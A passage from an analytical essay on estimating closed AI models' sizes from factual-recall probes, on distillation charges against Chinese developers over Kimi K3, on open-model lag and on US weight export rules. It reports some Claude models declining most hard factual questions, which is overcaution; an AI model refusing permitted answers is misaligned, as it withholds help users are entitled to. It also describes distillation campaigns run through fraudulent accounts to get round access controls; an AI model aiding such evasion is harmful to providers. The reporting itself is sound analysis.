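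A simpler calculation shows where such an error can come from. If *k* chips each read *B* bytes per second and spend a share *f* of their time reading weights, a model that stores each parameter in *b* bytes and produces *s* tokens per second for each user has roughly

*N ≈ k B f / (b s)*

parameters. An H200 reads about 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Assume that OpenAI runs GPT-4o on eight of them, that they spend half their time reading weights, and that each parameter takes one byte. At 125 tokens per second, the formula gives 8 × 4.8 trillion × 0.5 / 125, or about 154 billion parameters. If OpenAI stored each parameter in half a byte, as it roughly does for most of gpt-oss, the answer would be 307 billion. Sixteen chips instead of eight would also double it.

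The price should help outsiders estimate the number of chips, but only if they know how many customers share them. Eight chips cost $24 an hour. If they serve 64 customers at once, they produce 28.8 million tokens an hour, which works out to $0.83 per million. Sixteen chips producing the same output would cost $1.67 per million. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens, so either arrangement could be profitable, and outsiders don't know its profit margin. Software can also make a large model seem small. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass.

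Erdil's claim that models had shrunk relies on the leaked size of GPT-4. Without that figure, the main evidence from closed models is that they became faster and cheaper, which better software, newer chips or lower profit margins could also explain. Open models give firmer evidence because their sizes are known. By December 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests.

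Erdil estimated a probability of about 80% that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can check this forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

### Measuring size by factual knowledge

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't work out the year a small town in Maine was founded, so it has to store that fact in its weights. Experiments suggest that a model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this limit to estimate the size of closed models. Bojie Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, a start-up that makes AI assistants, published the first version in April 2026 and revised it that summer.

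The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from the capital of Norway to the country where a mountain called Tadekho Hill is (Canada). Li assigned most questions to tiers by giving them to six models of increasing size. For example, a 235-billion-parameter model answered a fourth-tier question correctly and a 32-billion-parameter model did not. None of the six could answer the questions in the last tier. Many of the hard questions ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and a paper, institution or colleague connected to their work.

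In the revised version, a model's score *A* is its average share of correct answers across the seven tiers. Li plotted the scores of 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against their sizes and fitted a line:

*A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242*

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for *N*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, so its estimated size is 10^((0.805 − 0.242) / 0.159), or about 3,500 billion parameters.

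Li also removed each open model in turn, fitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's size. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to 3.2 times the estimate.

| Closed model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
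| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 71.0% | 0.9 trillion | 0.3–2.8 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 0.6 trillion | 0.2–1.9 trillion |
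| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.2 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The intervals are so wide that those for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 overlap, even though one estimate is nine times the other. The largest estimates are the least certain, because very few of the open models had a trillion parameters or more. Li left out Google's newer Gemini models because he had used one of them to sort the questions.

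Unlike estimates based on price or speed, this method does not depend on a company's hardware or profit margin, and its scores reflect a model's total size. Among mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters. The method also seems to stay valid over time. Models of a given size released in 2026 scored about as well on the factual questions as those released in 2023, whereas scores on a graduate-level science test rose by about two points a month at constant size.

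Some of the estimates can be compared with other figures. Li treated MiniMax M3 as a closed model and estimated its size at 313 billion parameters. Its published size is 428 billion, well within the interval. GPT-4's score of 68.6% implies about 620 billion parameters, and the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is barely inside the interval. For GPT-4o, the line gives about 390 billion, twice Erdil's estimate.

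### What changed between versions

The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion. These figures spread quickly on social media. Two researchers who call themselves Benjamin and Lawrence then reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. They published their results on the forum LessWrong as *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026).

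That version took away a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess wrongly on most of the hard questions, so their scores in those tiers should have been negative. Li wrote that he had kept the negative scores, but his code replaced them with zero. This raised the average score of the smallest models from about −0.39 to 0.05 and made the line much flatter, so the same difference in score corresponded to a larger difference in size. An extra 10 percentage points multiplied the estimated size by about 4.8 with the negative scores replaced, and by 2.3 with them restored.

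Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists involved names that several well-cited researchers shared. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They saw the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to its scoring rules, and did not consider the new figure a better estimate of the model's true size.

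Li largely agreed. In the comments on the post, he wrote that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them. He listed results for 12 combinations of scoring rules and reference models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

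The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, so scores cannot be negative. Li also removed 89 faulty questions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking fell from 3.6 trillion to 538 billion, far below 1.2 trillion, the lower end of its first interval. The interval reflects only how much open models scatter around the line under one scoring rule, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use.

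The line fits open models about equally well with or without a penalty for wrong answers, so they can't settle whether to use one. But the penalty changes how the closed models rank by estimated size. Without it, GPT-4.1 is estimated to be four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. If each wrong answer loses two points and negative tier scores count as zero, Opus is estimated to be slightly larger, because GPT-4.1 guesses when it lacks the answer and Opus usually declines to respond.

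### Models that refuse to answer

Under the revised scoring, a model scores zero on a fact whether it doesn't know it or knows it but declines to state it. With thinking turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, version 4.7 scored 67.6% and version 4.8 scored 61.9%. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, the 11.6-point drop from 4.6 to 4.8 would mean the model had shrunk by a factor of 10^(11.6 / 15.9), or about 5.4.

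Li attributes the decline to refusals, which became more frequent in the later versions. Refusals can lower scores considerably. Among earlier Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the fifth-tier questions and scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% of them and scored 51.1%. The test's wording makes refusals more likely, because each question about a computer scientist includes an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. Asking for a best guess instead might recover some of the knowledge that refusals hide.

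Refusals are the more likely explanation for the Opus scores too, but Anthropic could have made Opus both smaller and more cautious.

Models tested twice with the same weights provide the clearest evidence that behaviour distorts the estimates. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 1.1 trillion parameters when it answers directly and 225 billion when it thinks first, because thinking made it more cautious. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the estimate is 2.2 trillion with thinking and 181 billion without. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has only 284 billion parameters, but the estimate is 1.5 trillion.

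Li left some open models out of the fit because they refused too often or because post-training had damaged their recall. This is reasonable when a model's true size is known. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can tell whether it should be left out for the same reasons, so the error in its estimated size is probably larger than a factor of 3.2.

### What shared mistakes reveal

Li used the same answers to examine whether a company had retrained a model or only updated it. Two models trained separately may both give the correct founding year of a minor museum, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong year. A model that a company has only updated keeps many of its predecessor's mistakes.

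The test uses the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers. For each pair of models, Li took the questions that both had answered wrongly, leaving out refusals, and calculated

*similarity = identical wrong answers / questions both got wrong*

He took a similarity of 0.30 or more as a sign that two models share base weights. Values from 0.10 to 0.30 suggest a common ancestor, and lower values suggest separate training. Models from different companies typically share no wrong answers.

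| Pair | Questions both got wrong | Similarity | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 0.89 | Updated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 0.09 | Retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0.00 | Retrained |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 15 | 0.13 | Borderline |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 0.10 | Common ancestor |

The first result agrees with Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as an update. The test also found a common ancestor for DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1. But it put every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in the retrained group, which would mean OpenAI did far more new training than one would expect from the version numbers. Li cautions that a heavily modified base model could give the same result.

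The samples are too small for firm conclusions, partly because cautious models give few wrong answers to compare. The two Sonnet models had two identical mistakes out of 15, and one fewer would have put them in the retrained group. Even if two models shared 18% of their mistakes, they would have no match in 15 questions about one time in 20. The result for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is therefore compatible with an update.

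Comparisons between companies are weaker still. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 shared 38% of their mistakes on 21 questions, which might suggest that one was trained on the other's outputs or that both were trained on the same text. However, Li compared about 14,000 such pairs, so a few high values could occur by chance. Errors in the answer key can also create false matches. The key listed the researcher Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his best-known work is on databases. If two models both answered databases, the test could count this as a shared mistake. Benjamin and Lawrence did not check these comparisons in detail, but warned that differences in how companies' models phrase their answers could distort them.

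### What a foreign developer could do with a size estimate

A developer that wants to match a rival's model might use its estimated size to plan hardware. For Claude Fable 5, the interval runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, one copy would need between 14 and 140 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a range too wide to be much help in deciding how many to buy.

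The cost of training is even harder to infer, because it depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training data. About 4% of gpt-oss-120b's parameters are active for each token, compared with 15% in the leaked description of GPT-4. If Fable 5's share lies between the two, it could have from about 50 billion to 1.7 trillion active parameters, and the amount of training data would still be unknown.

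The GPT-4 leak was more useful than a size estimate because it also gave the number of active parameters, the training data and the number of chips. If the leak was accurate, another company could work out that training GPT-4 took about 57 million A100 chip-hours and that a mixture of experts was workable at that scale. Even so, Meta rejected a mixture of experts for Llama 3.1 a year later.

Knowing whether rivals' models are growing or shrinking can be useful even if the estimates of their exact sizes are wrong. In April 2023 Sam Altman compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. Erdil explained that a company with many customers might prefer a smaller model trained on more data because it is cheaper to run. But a foreign developer could already see this trade-off in Meta's Llama 3 paper.

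A more reliable version of the shared-mistakes test would help a developer decide where to spend money. If a rival's improvement came from updating an existing model, a developer with a good downloaded base model might get a similar improvement through post-training alone. If the rival had trained a new base model, catching up would probably cost much more.

How much size matters also depends on what the developer wants to build. Li's results suggest that a model needs more parameters to remember more obscure facts, although a developer can connect a smaller model to a search engine instead. Reasoning has improved quickly without models getting larger, so a developer that mainly wants a model for mathematics or programming has less reason to care how large its rivals' models are.

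## Kimi K3 and the distillation charges

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model so far, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests but trailed the newest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. American companies and officials had made similar charges against Chinese developers since early 2025. If the charges are true, those developers learned part of what they know from closed models' answers rather than from publications.

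### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce them. Training uses the same loss as pretraining. If the teacher wrote the tokens *x_1* to *x_T*, the developer adjusts the student's weights to lower

*L_text = −Σ_t log q(x_t | x_<t)*

where *q* is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A developer that can see the teacher's own probabilities, *p*, can use a loss that covers every token *v* in the vocabulary at every position:

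*L_full = −Σ_t Σ_v p(v | x_<t) log q(v | x_<t)*

Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 70% as the next word in a sentence, "big" 20% and "huge" 10%. A sampled answer contains only one of these words, so the student learns nothing from it about the other two. Estimating the 20% with a standard error of four percentage points would take about 100 samples, whereas the full probabilities include it directly. The two losses are equal on average, so the student learns the same thing from sampled text, but less efficiently.

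Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean measured the difference on a speech recogniser in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A model trained with ordinary labels classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly when it had all the data, and 44.5% when it had only 3%. A model trained on the same 3% with the teacher's probabilities reached 57.0%.

Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher model can get its probabilities for every possible next token. Closed models provide probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens, and many of the newest provide none. The simple form of distillation from probabilities also requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer. The charges against Chinese companies therefore concern distillation from sampled text.

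Training on a teacher model's text can give a student model answers, a style of reasoning and habits such as checking a result or choosing the right software tool. The text doesn't reveal the teacher's weights, how many layers it has or how its developer trained it. The student keeps its own architecture, as the Qwen and Llama models did when DeepSeek fine-tuned them on R1's answers.

A student model also keeps most of its own limits. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But in targeted tests, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers did not cover, and a better base model helped more than additional answers. DeepSeek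 later got much larger gains in mathematics. Its 800,000 examples included long worked solutions, and the students' base models already contained a good deal of mathematical knowledge.

A developer can use a teacher model for more than copying its answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that favours strong countermeasures, also lists inventing new training tasks, cleaning data and grading a student model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is the most interesting of these, because judging a solution is often easier than writing one. A student that learns from grades could therefore in principle outperform its teacher, which is much harder to do by imitation alone.

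### OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek

OpenAI made the first prominent charge in January 2025, just after R1's release. It told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, which would break OpenAI's terms of use, but it did not publish that evidence. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

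DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published the reviewed version of its R1 paper and the exchanges with referees. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and that any OpenAI-generated text in its base model's training data came from ordinary web pages. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure this was true, but that other groups' reproductions suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

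The reproductions cannot show what was in DeepSeek's training data, and OpenAI has not disclosed its evidence, so the question remains as unresolved as it was in January 2025.

### Anthropic's charges of February 2026

A year later, Anthropic published far more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed the traffic to the three companies "with high confidence", based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

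The table shows what Anthropic reported and converts the exchanges into tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The conversion uses that estimate and assumes that exchanges were equally long at all three companies. For comparison, CNAS also cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

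| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Implied tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |

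CNAS claims that the volume exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. That is roughly true of MiniMax but wrong for DeepSeek, whose share is smaller than R1's fine-tuning data. Even the highest total, 400 billion tokens, is under 3% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. This much data could matter a great deal in post-training but could not replace pretraining.

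Some of the requests were meant to elicit Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces a plausible explanation that may differ from how Claude reached the answer but can still be good training material.

MiniMax provides the best evidence of intent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and compared the timing with the company's public plans. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Customers who only wanted a good assistant might switch as quickly, but they would be unlikely to send the large numbers of near-identical requests about a few skills that Anthropic describes.

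Anthropic did not publish the requests, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the developers it accused and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. It argued that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. The Insider reported that Beijing called complaints of this kind groundless. Fortune (2026) linked the dispute to an older argument about where standard industry practice becomes fraud, since nearly every large developer distils its own models.

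### The White House memorandum

The US government adopted the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). In it he stated that foreign entities, principally in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, and promised that the government would help companies defend themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have told a House of Representatives committee that they detected such activity from China, according to the security association ASIS International.

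Kratsios wrote that distillation does not let foreign developers reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He said it does let them release products that appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, benchmark scores make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. He also warned that developers could remove safeguards in the process.

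A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation", prompted by American unease about China's open models. This claim about motive could be correct even if every account Anthropic identified was real.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

The distillation charges mattered more because K3 performed so well. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that two independent indexes ranked it second and third among all models, and that it came first in a comparison of web-design code. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models, and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Holding the weights takes about 35 high-end chips, so relatively few of the people who can download K3 can run it.

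On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform built for the purpose. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained export-controlled Nvidia servers and used others in Thailand. He did not publish the information. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*.

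The best-known reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (*South China Morning Post*). Xian argued that if the charge were true, Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. An anonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May.

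Xian's sarcasm is fair as far as pretraining goes. Nobody could pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks, so K3 must have had most of its ability before Fable 5 reached the public. But developers add fine-tuning data late and can collect it quickly. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reported that Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, an average of 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed a little over three days to gather as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1, though it would have had little time left to train on them and test the result. Some customers may also have had access to Fable 5 before July, since Anthropic published its safety report on the model on 9 June.

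K3's own answers provided more evidence. A screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude spread online. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which a significant share of K3's answers identified it as Claude, according to The Insider. K3's training data therefore probably contained text written by Claude. This doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose, because many of Claude's answers are on the web.

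Later, in September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. If that is true, a few people who asked Kimi for its name may have been talking to Claude. Repeating Greenblatt's test on the downloaded weights would rule this out.

Several researchers doubted that distillation could account for K3. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that its performance could not "be explained away by distillation". His view carries some weight because OpenAI had made the first complaint and had a commercial reason to agree with the White House. Lambert, whose token estimate CNAS used to argue that the campaigns were large, thought that people overstated distillation's effect and that distillation was becoming less important as training methods changed. Shen quoted others who called the accusation "political" and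 "reckless", noted the lack of public evidence, and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument is relevant to whether "theft" is the right word, since Moonshot could have broken Anthropic's terms of service without infringing copyright.

If Moonshot did get the Nvidia servers, as alleged, it was probably doing a lot of its own training rather than merely copying. Training a model of K3's size takes a great many advanced chips, far more than fine-tuning one on another model's answers.

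### The charges of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Kratsios had. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said that Moonshot had used significant Fable 5 data to train K3.

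Some of the details don't hold up. The agencies list 12 American models from which they say DeepSeek distilled data to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek had released both models by January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period they describe. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone use it. The agencies also mention that MiniMax wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is ordinary use of the product, even if Anthropic had not permitted it, and an unknown number of the exchanges in the various counts may have been ordinary too.

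The agencies called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only the final training run, so it also left out much other spending.

Anthropic published new charges two days later. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had diverted nearly 300,000 customer requests in one instance, mainly to Claude Opus models. It said it believed Moonshot had then trained on the answers. Anthropic also alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. The introduction to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that one distillation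 case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but does not name the company responsible. This lends some support to the claim about K3, though the diverted requests went mostly to older models.

Moonshot declined to comment. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures.

### How far open models trail closed ones

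Any explanation of how foreign developers keep up has to start with how closely they follow. The open-weight lag is the time an open model takes to match a closed one, so nobody can calculate it for scores that only closed models have reached. Every published figure therefore describes the lag behind an earlier frontier.

Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by assuming that model *m* will score about

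*σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

on benchmark *b*. Here *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α_b* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all these numbers together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. The method compresses everything into a single number, though, so a model that is level in mathematics and a year behind in something else can look a few months behind overall.

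In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that open models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. NDTV reported that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, and named Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro among the open models that had caught up. The institute's figure predates K3, which Uren considered a significant advance over the models the institute had tested.

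Epoch estimated the gap at about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in May 2026. These figures do not support one technology executive's claim to NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon vanish. Both estimates are far below the upper end of the 5 to 22 months Epoch estimated in 2024, but it measured that range separately on individual tests, so the estimates are not directly comparable.

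By late September K3 had also fallen behind two newer Chinese models, scoring 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Nobody can say how many months that gap represents until an open model reaches 58.

All these figures probably understate the lag in what developers know how to do. They start from a closed model's release, but companies often test a model for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, a point Kratsios made in NSTM-4.

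### What explains the small gap

According to CNAS, measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. Outsiders have neither the full training data nor the distilled answers, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The available experiments are much smaller. The best is DeepSeek's comparison on a mid-sized Qwen model, in which distillation from R1 beat reinforcement learning alone by about 26 points in mathematics. According to CNAS, Epoch AI has also found that distillation improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks. DeepSeek's gain was large, but the student model was far smaller than R1. A company with a trillion-parameter base model and its own reinforcement learning has less to gain from distillation, because it can already produce good solutions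 itself.

CNAS argues that indirect evidence gives a clear answer even without the experiment. In its view, such competitive companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they distilled on this scale without benefiting. But at an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost only $1.5 to $4 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would find that worthwhile even for a slight improvement.

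CNAS also points out that China has few firms selling the expert-written data and training tasks that American developers buy, so Chinese developers may use American models as a substitute. This argument is more convincing, and it fits the skills that Anthropic saw them target. If it is right, distillation probably helps mostly with coding and tool use, where good training tasks are expensive to make. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests than on abstract puzzles. But as CNAS concedes, this may simply be because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

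In the published counts, the companies that distilled more do not consistently have better models, which counts against the US agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, yet V4-Pro was among the models with which the UK institute measured the lag. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot in the February figures, and Alibaba had more than six times as many in the summer, but Moonshot's K3 ranked above both companies' models when it came out. The test is rough because Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, well-chosen questions may matter more than their number, and Alibaba may not yet have released the models it trained on those answers.

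Published research explains more of the common starting point. By 2026 a Chinese developer could read how Meta chose its data and scaled its training, and how DeepSeek trained R1 to reason. It could also legally distil from R1 or another open model. The Allen Institute took this route with Olmo 3 and came within a few points of strong open-weight models. But Olmo 3 has only 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of what the same methods could achieve with a budget like Moonshot's.

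The rest is the developers' own work, which for K3 must have included pretraining the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot could not have obtained the resulting weights from a paper or from Claude's answers. Distillation more plausibly shortened the last stage, in which Moonshot trained its base model to perform well at programming and agentic tasks. If so, losing access to Claude might delay a company like Moonshot by some months on those skills, and by much less on everything else.

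Cutting off access would test this, but American companies have not yet managed to do so. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February, after counting 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot. It then attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the three months from May.

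## Export rules for model weights

Anthropic barred Chinese customers under its own policy, with limited success. Governments have tried to control the weights themselves, which are worth more to a rival than a model's answers. The United States issued a rule on exporting weights in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later. China proposed a broader one in October 2026. Export licensing developed for goods that a seller ships to a buyer, so officials in both countries had to decide how to treat a developer that posts its weights on a public website.

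### The US rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that limits sales of advanced chips to China, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Much of the rule dealt with chips, but it also contained the first US export controls on AI model weights, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

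The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. The threshold was high for the time. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a little over a third of the threshold. By the *6ND* rule, training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 42 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

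BIS also claimed authority over the weights of some closed models that foreign companies had trained outside the United States, arguing that the companies used chips made with American technology. A company in Dubai that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send the weights to another country.

The rule exempted published weights because of an older principle that US export regulations do not apply to published technology and software. "Published" roughly means that the public can obtain the material and is free to pass it on. A file that anyone can download from a public website generally qualifies. To control open weights, BIS would have had to narrow a principle that also protects scientific papers and open-source software, and opponents would probably have challenged the change in court as a limit on free speech.

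As a result, an American company would have needed a licence to sell its weights to a foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The rule would have mattered most to companies that wanted to run their own closed models in foreign data centres, because the weights must be stored where the chips are. It would have made little difference to a foreign developer trying to learn from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sell their best weights to competitors anyway, and the rule did not restrict papers, downloadable models or the answers customers received through an API.

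On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Steptoe, the Trump administration also said that the rule would have damaged US diplomatic relations. BIS stopped enforcement immediately and promised a formal notice and a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS gave no timetable. Both reasons apply more naturally to the worldwide limits on chips than to the control on weights, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the administration opposed controlling weights.

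Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reported that a year later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration's Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to a single model, Claude Fable 5. The 2025 rule had covered only the transfer of weights, but this order also affected people who would have used the model without having a copy of its weights.

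### The July 2026 letter on open weights

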